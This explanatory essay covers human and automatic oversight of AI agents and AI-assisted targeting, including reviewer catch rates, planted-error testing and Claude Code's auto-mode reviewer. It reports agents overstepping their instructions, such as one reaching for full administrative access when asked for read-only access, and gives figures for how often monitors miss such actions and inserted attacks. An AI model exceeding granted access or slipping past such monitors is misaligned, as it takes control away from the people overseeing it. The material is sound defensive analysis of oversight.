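Supporters of AI in targeting argue that it can improve human judgement by saving analysts time. If software gathers the images, signals and maps, analysts can spend their hours working out whether a building is still in military use and who else is inside. Software can also make checks that people forget. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. For example, it could flag a target that a map labels as a school. The US government has also argued, in a 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians.

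Critics reply that armies use the time saved to carry out more strikes, and they can cite military statements as well as anonymous sources. The new American doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it and "increase the tempo of operations". Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting in 2021, he said, an AI system produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. His figures support the claim that software can multiply targets, but they compare peacetime with war, so software may account for only part of the rise.

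Suppose ten analysts work a total of 80 hours a day, and each target takes four hours to prepare and one to review, so they can handle 16 targets a day. New software then cuts preparation to ten minutes per target. Suppose 10% of proposed targets are mistakes, and reviewers catch 50% of those mistakes when they spend 14 minutes on each target, 80% when they spend an hour, and 95% when they spend almost five hours.

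| Use of the saved time | Targets a day | Review of each | Mistaken targets approved a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 16 | 1 h | 0.3 |
| All of it goes to review | 16 | 4 h 50 min | 0.1 |
| Review stays the same | 68 | 1 h | 1.4 |
| Commanders ask for 200 targets | 200 | 14 min | 10 |

In the third row, the reviewers are as careful as before but approve about four times as many mistaken targets because they have more targets to review. A commander who reported only the share of mistakes would see no change. If better software reduced mistaken proposals from 10% to 2%, these reviewers would approve about 0.3 mistaken targets a day, roughly as many as before, though with four times as many strikes. At 200 targets a day, they would still approve two mistaken targets a day.

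Mistaken strikes could rise without the software making a war more harmful overall, because an army without it might fight for longer, or use heavier weapons against targets it understood less well. Supporters have to show that the army would have done so, while critics have to show that it would have left the extra targets alone if it had not had the software.

Researchers could test both positions by comparing records from before and after a military introduced such software. The records would need to show how many targets each unit considered, how long reviewers spent on each target, how many they refused and how many strikes followed. Supporters would have a strong case if review time rose and the number of strikes followed the intensity of the fighting as it had before, while critics would have one if review time fell and strikes rose faster than the fighting explained. The fairest comparison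 would be between units that received the software at different times during the same campaign, since changes in the war would affect all of them. Independent investigators would also have to examine a sample of strikes on the ground, because a military in a hurry will notice fewer of its own mistakes.

Little of this information is public. Congress receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but the report may not cover software that only proposes targets. Some of the records may never exist. Three of the ten officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The Pentagon office that teaches staff about responsible-AI principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

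## Choosing which decisions reach a person

Nobody can check everything an AI agent does, so somebody has to decide which actions need approval. On average, asking a person is worthwhile when

p × L × c > k

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, c is the reviewer's catch rate, and k is the cost of asking. The left side is the loss that asking prevents on average.

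Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful (p = 0.001) and each harmful action would cost the company $50,000. The expected loss is then $50 per action. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, would prevent an average of $6.80 in losses per action, while reviewers who catch 80% would prevent $40. If each request costs $10, the company should ask only the reviewers who catch 80%.

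The catch rate matters less when an action is far from the borderline, as these invented figures show.

| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Value of asking at 13.6% | Value of asking at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that the user can restore | 2% | $20 | $0.05 | $0.32 |
| Change a setting on a live server | 0.1% | $50,000 | $6.80 | $40 |
| Permanently delete customer records | 1% | $100,000 | $136 | $800 |

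If asking a reviewer costs $10, it is never worth asking about the file edit, and it is worth asking about the deletion with either group of reviewers. It is worth asking about the server setting only if the catch rate is above 20%.

Even when asking for approval is worthwhile, it may not be enough. With a catch rate of 13.6%, $864 of the $1,000 expected loss from the deletion remains. Moving the records to an archive would reduce L itself and could easily prevent more harm than the approval does.

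### What a request costs

The cost k includes the reviewer's time and the work wasted by mistaken refusals. If an engineer costs the company $120 an hour, a three-minute check costs $6. If the engineer refuses 12% of safe requests and each mistaken refusal wastes $20 of work, that adds about $2.40.

A request can also leave the reviewer less attentive to later ones. Suppose the engineer will review 20 more requests that day, each with an expected loss of $50. If one extra request lowers the catch rate for each of them by two percentage points, as happens in Turan's model once the reviewer starts to tire, it adds 20 × $50 × 0.02 = $20 to the cost of asking. At an 80% catch rate, asking about the server setting would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent an expected loss of $40 at a total cost of $28.40. Asking about the file edit would cost at least $20 to prevent an expected loss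 of 32 cents.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, reach a similar conclusion about questions from agents that lack information, such as which time zone to use in a sales report. In their model, several agents share one person's attention, and each can ask, search for the answer itself or get on with other work. They prove that no policy that considers each task separately is optimal in general, because answering one agent delays the others. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other had an average loss 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it doesn't address the catch rate.

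The same assumption leads some simpler rules to send too many decisions to a person. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent hands a decision to a person when its confidence is below 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). With a labour cost of $10 and an error cost of $50,000, the threshold is 99.98%, so an agent that is 99.9% confident should ask. Asking is worth the labour cost if the person catches every error, but at a catch rate of 13.6% it costs more than it saves.

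*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior AI agent that can pass its work to a senior agent, which may also be wrong. At the end of a task, the junior should escalate if its confidence in its own answer is below q − γ/L, where q is the chance that the senior gets it right, γ is the penalty for escalating and L is the loss from a wrong answer. If the senior is less reliable than the junior, escalation is never worthwhile, however small γ is. Human approval is different because the reviewer does not have to produce a better answer. Someone who could not have written the agent's code may still recognise that the code would delete the wrong folder.

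The company has four main ways to ask less often, and it can combine them.

| Design | What reaches the person | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The intended steps, before work begins | One request replaces many |
| Checkpoints | The work so far, at chosen moments | Mistakes come to light before later steps build on them |
| Standing rules | Actions in classes marked "ask" | The person settles some questions in advance |
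| Automatic reviewer | Cases that a program does not settle | The person sees fewer harmless requests |

### Approving a plan

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may well examine plans more closely. A plan describes a whole approach instead of a single command, and it usually arrives before the agent has done much work, so rejecting it wastes little.

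However, the rejection rate does not measure how well users detect harm. Suppose users reject 39 of 100 plans because they would prefer a different approach, and accept the other 61, including one that would delete the wrong records. They have caught no harmful plans. Conversely, if 3% of individual requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject only 3%. Researchers would have to plant the same harmful action in both plans and individual requests to find out which form of approval catches more harmful actions.

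The 39% is better evidence that plans help users express what they want. An engineer who sees the plan "delete all 40,000 duplicates" can ask for an archive instead before the agent has prepared anything. This is useful even if engineers are no better at spotting the dangerous plans.

An agent can also depart from an approved plan. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial AI agents on tasks such as booking a trip. The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one case, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screen showed 9 July selected. A plan with the correct date would not have prevented this. The program that runs the agent has to compare each important action with the plan and request approval again if they differ.

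### Checkpoints during a task

Seven of the eight people disliked checking the work only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, explained the correction, and waited while the agent repeated everything from that point. Zhou and colleagues call this pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo, and use it to calculate when an agent should stop for a check.

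Their model treats each step as having some chance of being correct, and assumes that one mistake spoils everything after it. If the user has verified the work up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Fₘ × (Dₘ + Kₘ + Rₘ + V(m − 1))

C is the time for the check, and P is the chance that every step since the last check is correct. V is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step. The sum covers each step m where the first mistake could be. Fₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step m, and Dₘ, Kₘ and Rₘ are the times needed to find that mistake, explain the correction and redo the work. The calculation then resumes from step m − 1, the last step that the user knows is right, because the agent could make another mistake when it repeats the work.

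A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the quickest schedule of checks. In one example with five steps, the first two succeed 70% of the time and the rest 85% to 90%. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. It skips the check after step 4 because a mistake there is fairly unlikely and the step would take little time to redo.

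The benefit of an extra check partway through a task depends heavily on where the mistake occurs. Suppose an agent needs eight steps to fill a shopping cart, at 20 seconds each, and makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to repeat seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent repeats only three, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake is at step 7, the agent repeats two steps under either schedule. The extra check shortens the search for the mistake but also takes time.

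Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task in two ways, with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the agent made an early mistake and about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

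The agent made a mistake in every task used for this comparison. At the accuracy rates the researchers gave the model, about a third of tasks would contain no mistake, and a checkpoint would only add time to them. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore probably be smaller than 13.54%.

Participants also wanted few checks on tasks they considered simple, such as filling a shopping cart, although agents often got these tasks wrong. Users' sense of difficulty may therefore be a poor guide to where checks are needed.

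The model counts only lost time. A wrong item in a shopping cart takes a few minutes to fix, but an agent cannot recover data after deleting the only copy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could have mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be. For the database, that means a check immediately before the deletion, even if the quickest schedule would put it elsewhere.

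### Standing rules that keep asking

With a standing rule, a person can decide on a whole class of actions at once. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan compared such rules with individual approval and automatic review. All 113 participants supervised the same 18 simulated actions, seven of which were unwanted.

The 35 people in the standing-rules group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who approved every action individually, and 14.5 points less than people with automatic review. The second difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan later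 added some people to the standing-rules group without random assignment, but the results were similar when they were excluded.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that took effect in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15.

Standing rules gave weaker protection mainly because people in that group approved 67% of the unwanted actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the individual-approval group. If they had approved only 40%, their rules and refusals together would have blocked about 61% of the unwanted actions, roughly the same as individual approval. The many "ask" rules do not fully explain the weaker protection, because the individual-approval group had to answer a request for every action.

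Part of this gap may be a selection effect. Cautious people who chose "never" for a class saw no requests from it, so the remaining answers came from more permissive people. But selection can't explain the whole gap, because 15 of the 35 people with standing rules approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, compared with 7 of the 34 people who approved actions individually. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

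Both requests to read private information were unwanted, so a "never" rule for that class would have stopped them without blocking any useful work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since participants didn't know what requests would come. Across all classes, "never" rules blocked 31 unwanted actions but also 11 actions that the task required.

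Standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. Total time, including the time to set the rules, fell from 142 to 129 seconds, but this difference could be due to chance. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, because people set the rules only once. The experiment is weaker evidence about serious harm, because several of the unwanted actions were minor, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, and some participants may have been glad of them.

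Programmers who use real agents often have the opposite problem and permit too much in advance. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives an agent almost the same freedom. A rule created to avoid having to approve harmless scripts can therefore also allow a deletion.

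Narrower rules might help with both problems. Yan suggests a system could detect when a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, then offer a rule that covers only that person. The system could also show users examples of the requests an "ask" rule would produce before they save the rule.

Rules also need a program that can classify actions. Yan tested an AI model that sorted tools by their names, descriptions and expected inputs. A simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan concludes that this kind of sorting is too unreliable to be the only barrier.

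### How an automatic reviewer reaches a verdict

Claude Code's auto mode can work without a rule for every class of action. It immediately allows some actions, including reading and searching files, which change nothing, and edits inside the project, which the user can normally undo. It also follows the user's own rules, except those broad enough to permit almost any command.

The remaining actions go to a separate AI model, the automatic reviewer. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking. If the result is to block, it examines the action again and reasons through it before giving a verdict. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one could not lead the reviewer to permit a dangerous action.

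An employee at the company once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode stopped it because that level of access went far beyond the request.

When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the reason to the agent rather than automatically asking a person. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode falls back to manual approval. If there is no screen on which to ask for approval, the program ends the session instead.

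In tests that Anthropic published before making auto mode the default, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The engineer's approval of a database clean-up is similarly ambiguous.

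An automatic reviewer can also make human review more useful by filtering out harmless requests. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the error rates above, the reviewer would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless actions. If the company sent all 48 blocked actions to the engineer, about 17% of the requests would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% if the engineer reviewed every action. The engineer would have fewer requests to review and more reason to read them.

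Asking a person about actions the reviewer permits is usually worth much less. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed. At that rate, adding a human check to the $50,000 server example would be worth about 28 cents per action. If the possible loss were $5 million and a careful person caught 80% of the remaining dangerous actions, the same check would be worth about $440. This supports Anthropic's advice that users still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

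### Comparing real sessions

In Anthropic's sample of flagged sessions from real projects, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, scored at least 7 out of 10. Manual approval also had the higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison could be misleading if the safety systems flagged sessions differently in each mode. Suppose each mode had 24 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

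Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. They may have picked manual approval for riskier work, while people who gave their agents more freedom may have preferred auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for several plans on 14 August 2026, which allows a fairer test. Researchers could compare the rate of serious harm shortly before and after the change, counting all sessions and not only those the safety systems flagged. Randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other would be even better.

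The reviewer also missed some of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use. Yan also cites a test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automatic permission systems missed some actions that went too far.

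These weaknesses now affect more people. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. A project's settings can't turn on auto mode for someone who opens the project, so a stranger can't use them to change how much oversight the user has.

### Agents that decide when to ask

An agent could also be trained to recognise important decisions itself and ask a person about them. John Schulman, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, proposed this in a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He was considering a future where AI systems outperform people at nearly every job and companies have strong incentives to let them run whole institutions. He suggested requiring the AI to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone.

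Under his proposal, the person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, rather than just click "OK". The AI might need to teach them the background, and perhaps quiz them to check their understanding.

This would raise both the catch rate and the cost of asking. If the explanation and quiz took ten minutes, they would cost $20 of the engineer's time. In the server example, raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 80% would be worth an extra $33.20, so the quiz would pay for itself if it had that effect, but Schulman presented no experiment showing that it would. If the agent wrote the quiz, the engineer could also pass it by understanding a mistaken explanation. The engineer could avoid this by comparing pairs of customer records directly.

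Schulman called his idea preliminary and "deeply flawed". He expected pressure to remove the requirement because it would slow things down. He thought the most serious objection was that regulators might use the requirement to stop AI systems from doing useful work, which he compared to a union's success in keeping conductors on New York's subway trains.

Relying on the agent to notice consequential decisions is also risky, because an agent that has mistaken two customers for one may see deleting a customer record as routine and never ask. Agents can still usefully ask when they are unsure, but a separate program should require approval for actions that the company already knows are dangerous.

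The international consensus written by researchers, companies and officials after a May 2026 meeting in Singapore also rejects having a person approve every action, because agents now carry out too many steps. It recommends that people decide at defined points, chosen based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Singapore's guidance for companies lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user as reasons to ask for human approval.

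The consensus also supports relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. This fits the decision rule, since a lower p makes each request less valuable. But evidence about rare harm accumulates slowly. After n independent actions without harm, the company can be 95% confident only that the agent's rate of harm is below about 3/n, so it would need about 3,000 harmless actions to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. Even then, the record applies only to similar work, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

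## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

A company needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch to decide which requests are worth sending to them. The approval rate, which most approval software already records, is a poor substitute because it hardly changes even when reviewers miss nearly every error.

If 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the other 990, an approval rate of 99.0%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful requests, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and refuses nothing else approves about 99.9%. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point, although the perfect reviewer catches every harmful request and the other catches about a seventh of them.

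Real reviewers also refuse harmless requests, often because they want the agent to do something else. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so they refuse 30 in every 1,000. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 10 in every 1,000 prompts were harmful, reviewers with the same 97% approval rate could have refused all 10 or none of them.

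| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% | 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 25 of 990 | 97% | 50% |
| 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% | 0% |

The approval rate limits the catch rate only when harmful prompts outnumber refusals. If 5% of prompts were harmful, users who refuse 3% of prompts could catch at most 60% of the harmful ones. Anthropic does not report what share of real prompts was harmful, so the 97% approval rate doesn't show whether its users review well or badly.

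### Planting errors on purpose

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is for the company to deliberately insert harmful or wrong proposals and prevent them from taking effect. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection. Airports now use it on a large scale in a system called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the security screener notices.

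The first step is to choose realistic cases. To test the engineer, the company could take a genuine clean-up request and add 300 records of customers who share a name but live at different addresses. Past accidents and near misses are also good sources. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 projected images, and found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, a threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Images with loose items in a tray looked unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with 8% for those with a bag.

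Reviewers can also recognize a planted request by its mistakes, such as naming a folder that doesn't exist. Some airport systems avoid such mistakes by using complete images of packed bags, which staff can check beforehand. A company could likewise write whole requests in advance and have someone who knows the database check them for oddities.

The company must then ensure that approving a planted request does nothing. This is easy with an X-ray image, because the bag never contained the bomb. With an agent, the program that carries out commands must identify the planted request and discard the approval itself, without relying on the agent. A refusal can also have consequences, since an engineer who spots an apparent attack may disconnect a server or wake a colleague. Airport systems deal with this by immediately telling the screener whether the threat was a projection, and if it was, the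 screener examines the bag again without it. The engineer should also be told about the test straight after answering, then review the genuine request that the planted one replaced.

Reviewers may know that tests take place, but they must not know when. Airports typically insert images of threats into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags, chosen at random. If planted requests loaded more slowly than real ones, or always came on the first Monday of the month, reviewers could recognize them and the measurement would be ruined.

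Scoring needs more than the share of planted errors that reviewers refuse, because somebody who refuses everything would score 100%. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise, to separate four outcomes. In an approval system, these are refusing a harmful request, approving a harmful one, refusing a harmless one and approving a harmless one. A common measure of how well a person separates harmful from harmless is

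d′ = z(catch rate) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2.5. Another who catches 90% but refuses 30% of harmless requests has a d′ of about 1.8. The second reviewer stops more harm, but by being more suspicious of everything and not by judging better. To calculate d′, the company also needs a set of requests that it knows are harmless.

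The company's response to the results depends on who makes the mistakes. Many airports, following EU rules, retrain screeners who fall below a minimum score and let them resume work only after they pass a separate test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed canaries could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining. But if nearly all the engineers miss the same planted error, the request probably hides something they need, and rewriting it would help more than retraining them.

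Recording when in a session reviewers miss errors is also useful. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study of projected threats in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A company that found a similar pattern could shorten its review sessions.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the company's engineers catch 40 of 50 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 80%, but luck could have moved it several points either way. A standard formula for the 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

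(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. That is precise enough for some decisions. In the earlier example of a change to a live server, asking was worthwhile at any catch rate above 20%, so the company can safely keep asking.

A reviewer who misses one harmful request in ten has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, so a perfect score on 30 tests is still consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. Comparing two approval screens takes many more tests. If a new screen raised the catch rate from 80% to 90%, the company would need about 200 planted errors on each screen for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

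Measuring individuals is harder still. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years to find out how reliable a screener's score was. Reliability is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences in skill rather than chance. They describe a reliability of 0.7, or 70% real variation, as enough for comparing groups, and recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person.

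They split each screener's results into two random halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. They then used the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the effect of more tests:

r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. In the first half-year, a screener needed 93 projected threats for a reliability of 0.7, 159 for 0.8 and 357 for 0.9. By the last half-year these numbers had risen to 189, 324 and 728, and no screener had seen as many as 728.

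Buser and colleagues think the numbers rose because screeners' scores rose. When most people catch more than 90% of planted threats, it is hard to tell a good screener from an excellent one. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

Few software reviewers would see enough planted errors to be scored individually. If errors were planted in 2.9% of requests, the rate at this airport, an engineer who answers 20 requests a day would take about 170 working days to see 100. A small company would do better to combine the results of all its engineers.

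### Whether test scores predict real detection

Airports can check screeners' scores on projected threats against their results in covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the 1,184 covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had almost 1.5 times the odds of catching the item, equivalent to a success rate of about 85% rather than 79%.

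However, the projection scores were higher than the covert-test results, so Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who catches 90% of projected threats to catch 90% of real ones. An earlier study they cite found a moderate correlation between the two measures in one set of data and none in another. The airport evidence supports using planted errors to compare people or periods, but the catch rate for planted errors probably overstates the rate for real ones.

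A covert test also covers more of the process, because a real item in a bag can test the manual search as well as the X-ray. The company could do something similar by putting confusing customer records into a copy of its database and letting the agent find them. Unlike a planted request, which tests only the engineer's part, this would show whether the agent makes the mistake, whether the request reveals the mistake, whether the engineer notices it, and whether the refusal works.

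There is no comparable record for AI agents of planted errors in everyday work. Anthropic's experiment took place in an artificial setting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes regularly testing reviewers at banks with planted errors, but leaves open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

### Signals in the approval log

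Planting errors takes effort, so Hsu and colleagues also want banks to use evidence that approval systems already record. Their draft, from a working group at the non-profit MLCommons, proposes a standard description of each agent a bank uses, including how much the agent does without a person. A bank could claim that a person approves every important action only if it had logs showing that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the logs showed that reviewers approve reflexively, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of the agent's settings.

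Mitchell and colleagues propose similar signals and also suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Each signal has innocent explanations and can also give false reassurance.

| Signal | Possible sign of weak review | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | Answers get faster, or take no longer when requests are more complicated | Experts recognise familiar requests quickly; a long delay may be a coffee break |
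| Edits | Reviewers never change a proposal | A good proposal needs no changes; correcting a spelling mistake counts as an edit |
| Refusals | Reviewers disagree less often over time | The agent may have improved; reviewers may refuse for reasons of taste |
| Requests for more information | Reviewers stop asking, even about risky actions | A clear request leaves fewer questions; opening a file is not the same as reading it |

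Decision times are most useful when they are too short for the reviewer to have read the request. Nobody can read the 90-word database request in two seconds, so an engineer who approves it that quickly has not read it all. If the approval takes two minutes, the log does not show whether the engineer spent that time reading. A company can therefore use the log to find approvals that were almost certainly careless, but not to confirm that the rest were careful.

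Planted errors can help a company interpret its own logs. If engineers missed 60% of planted errors when they answered within five seconds but 15% when they took longer, the company would have reason to look closely at its fast approvals. If the miss rate were the same at every speed, response time would be a poor warning sign in that office. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that field tests are still needed to determine where the thresholds should be.

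A second person can also recheck a sample of past approvals. The sample is realistic because the requests are real, but this method is slow when harmful actions are rare. If one approved action in 1,000 is harmful, rechecking 200 approvals will find 0.2 harmful actions on average. Planting 50 errors takes less work and gives far more information about how often reviewers miss them.

### How much credit a human response can earn

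Process plants must also decide how far to rely on an operator. Many use layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a fault by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. Suppose the level control on a chemical tank fails once in ten years, the operator fails to deal with the high-level alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

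Analysts conventionally assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces the risk by at most a factor of ten, unless a more detailed study justifies a higher figure. This limit is a cautious round number and is not based on measurements of a particular crew.

Even the factor of ten applies only under certain conditions. The alarm must work independently of the equipment whose failure caused the problem, because a stuck level sensor could both cause a tank to overfill and keep the alarm silent. The operator must have enough time to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and complete the response, so an operator with only seconds to act would normally earn no credit. The plant also needs a clear procedure, trained staff who are always available, and a way to test that the response works. A second operator who relies on the same alarm would not normally earn another factor of ten, since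 a false reading could mislead both.

A measured catch rate can be converted into a factor of risk reduction. Reviewers who catch 80% of harmful requests let a fifth through, so they reduce the risk by a factor of five. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the factor is less than 1.2. A factor of ten requires a catch rate of at least 90%, which a score of 40 out of 50 does not support. Thirty catches without a miss would just support it at 95% confidence, but only for errors like the planted ones. Supporting a factor of 100 at the same confidence would take about 300 catches without a miss.

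The database request would also fail the independence condition, because the agent that proposes the deletion writes the summary. By process-plant standards, the engineer's approval would earn no credit until a separate program supplied the facts. A ten-second deadline would also rule out credit. The convention was not designed for approval requests, which are far more frequent than plant alarms, but it usefully requires anyone claiming credit for human review to justify it.

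### Objections to testing reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors and approval logs are a form of workplace surveillance. A company could reuse the data to judge employees' performance, and Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores on similar tests. An engineer who might lose a bonus for missing one planted error has a reason to reject anything doubtful, which would slow the work without improving the engineer's judgement.

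Small samples also make individual penalties unfair. An engineer who catches four of five planted errors has a measured rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 96%. The company could report results by team and show individual results only to the person concerned, but then it could not identify someone who misses nearly everything. That matters more at an airport than in an office updating a customer list. Where individual checks are necessary, a separate test after retraining is fairer than a penalty based on a few misses.

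Reviewers can also learn to score better without catching more errors. Mitchell and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to aim at it. Engineers can leave the window open if the company rewards slow approvals, or refuse harmless requests if it rewards refusals. Scores on planted errors are harder to fake, but people may learn to recognise the errors. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 threat images each and replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Scores still rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from better detection rather than familiarity with the images.

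Managers can also game the measure by planting errors that anyone would notice. Hsu and colleagues propose that an independent assessor run the tests for their highest level of assurance.

Planted errors also make harm seem more common than it is. Airports do this deliberately, because screeners are more likely to miss rare threats. But the measured catch rate then describes reviewers who see harm often. If the company tests its engineers for a month and stops, their catch rate may fall once harmful requests become rare again. The company would have to keep planting errors for the measured rate to still apply.

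Planting many harmful test requests can change how people respond to real ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the company plants another 29. About 97% of the harmful requests that engineers catch will then be tests, and an engineer may stop treating them as urgent. Telling the engineer immediately which ones were tests helps, but Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe when the machine reports that no projection was present. A threat they spotted in that bag could be real, which is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to continue covert tests.

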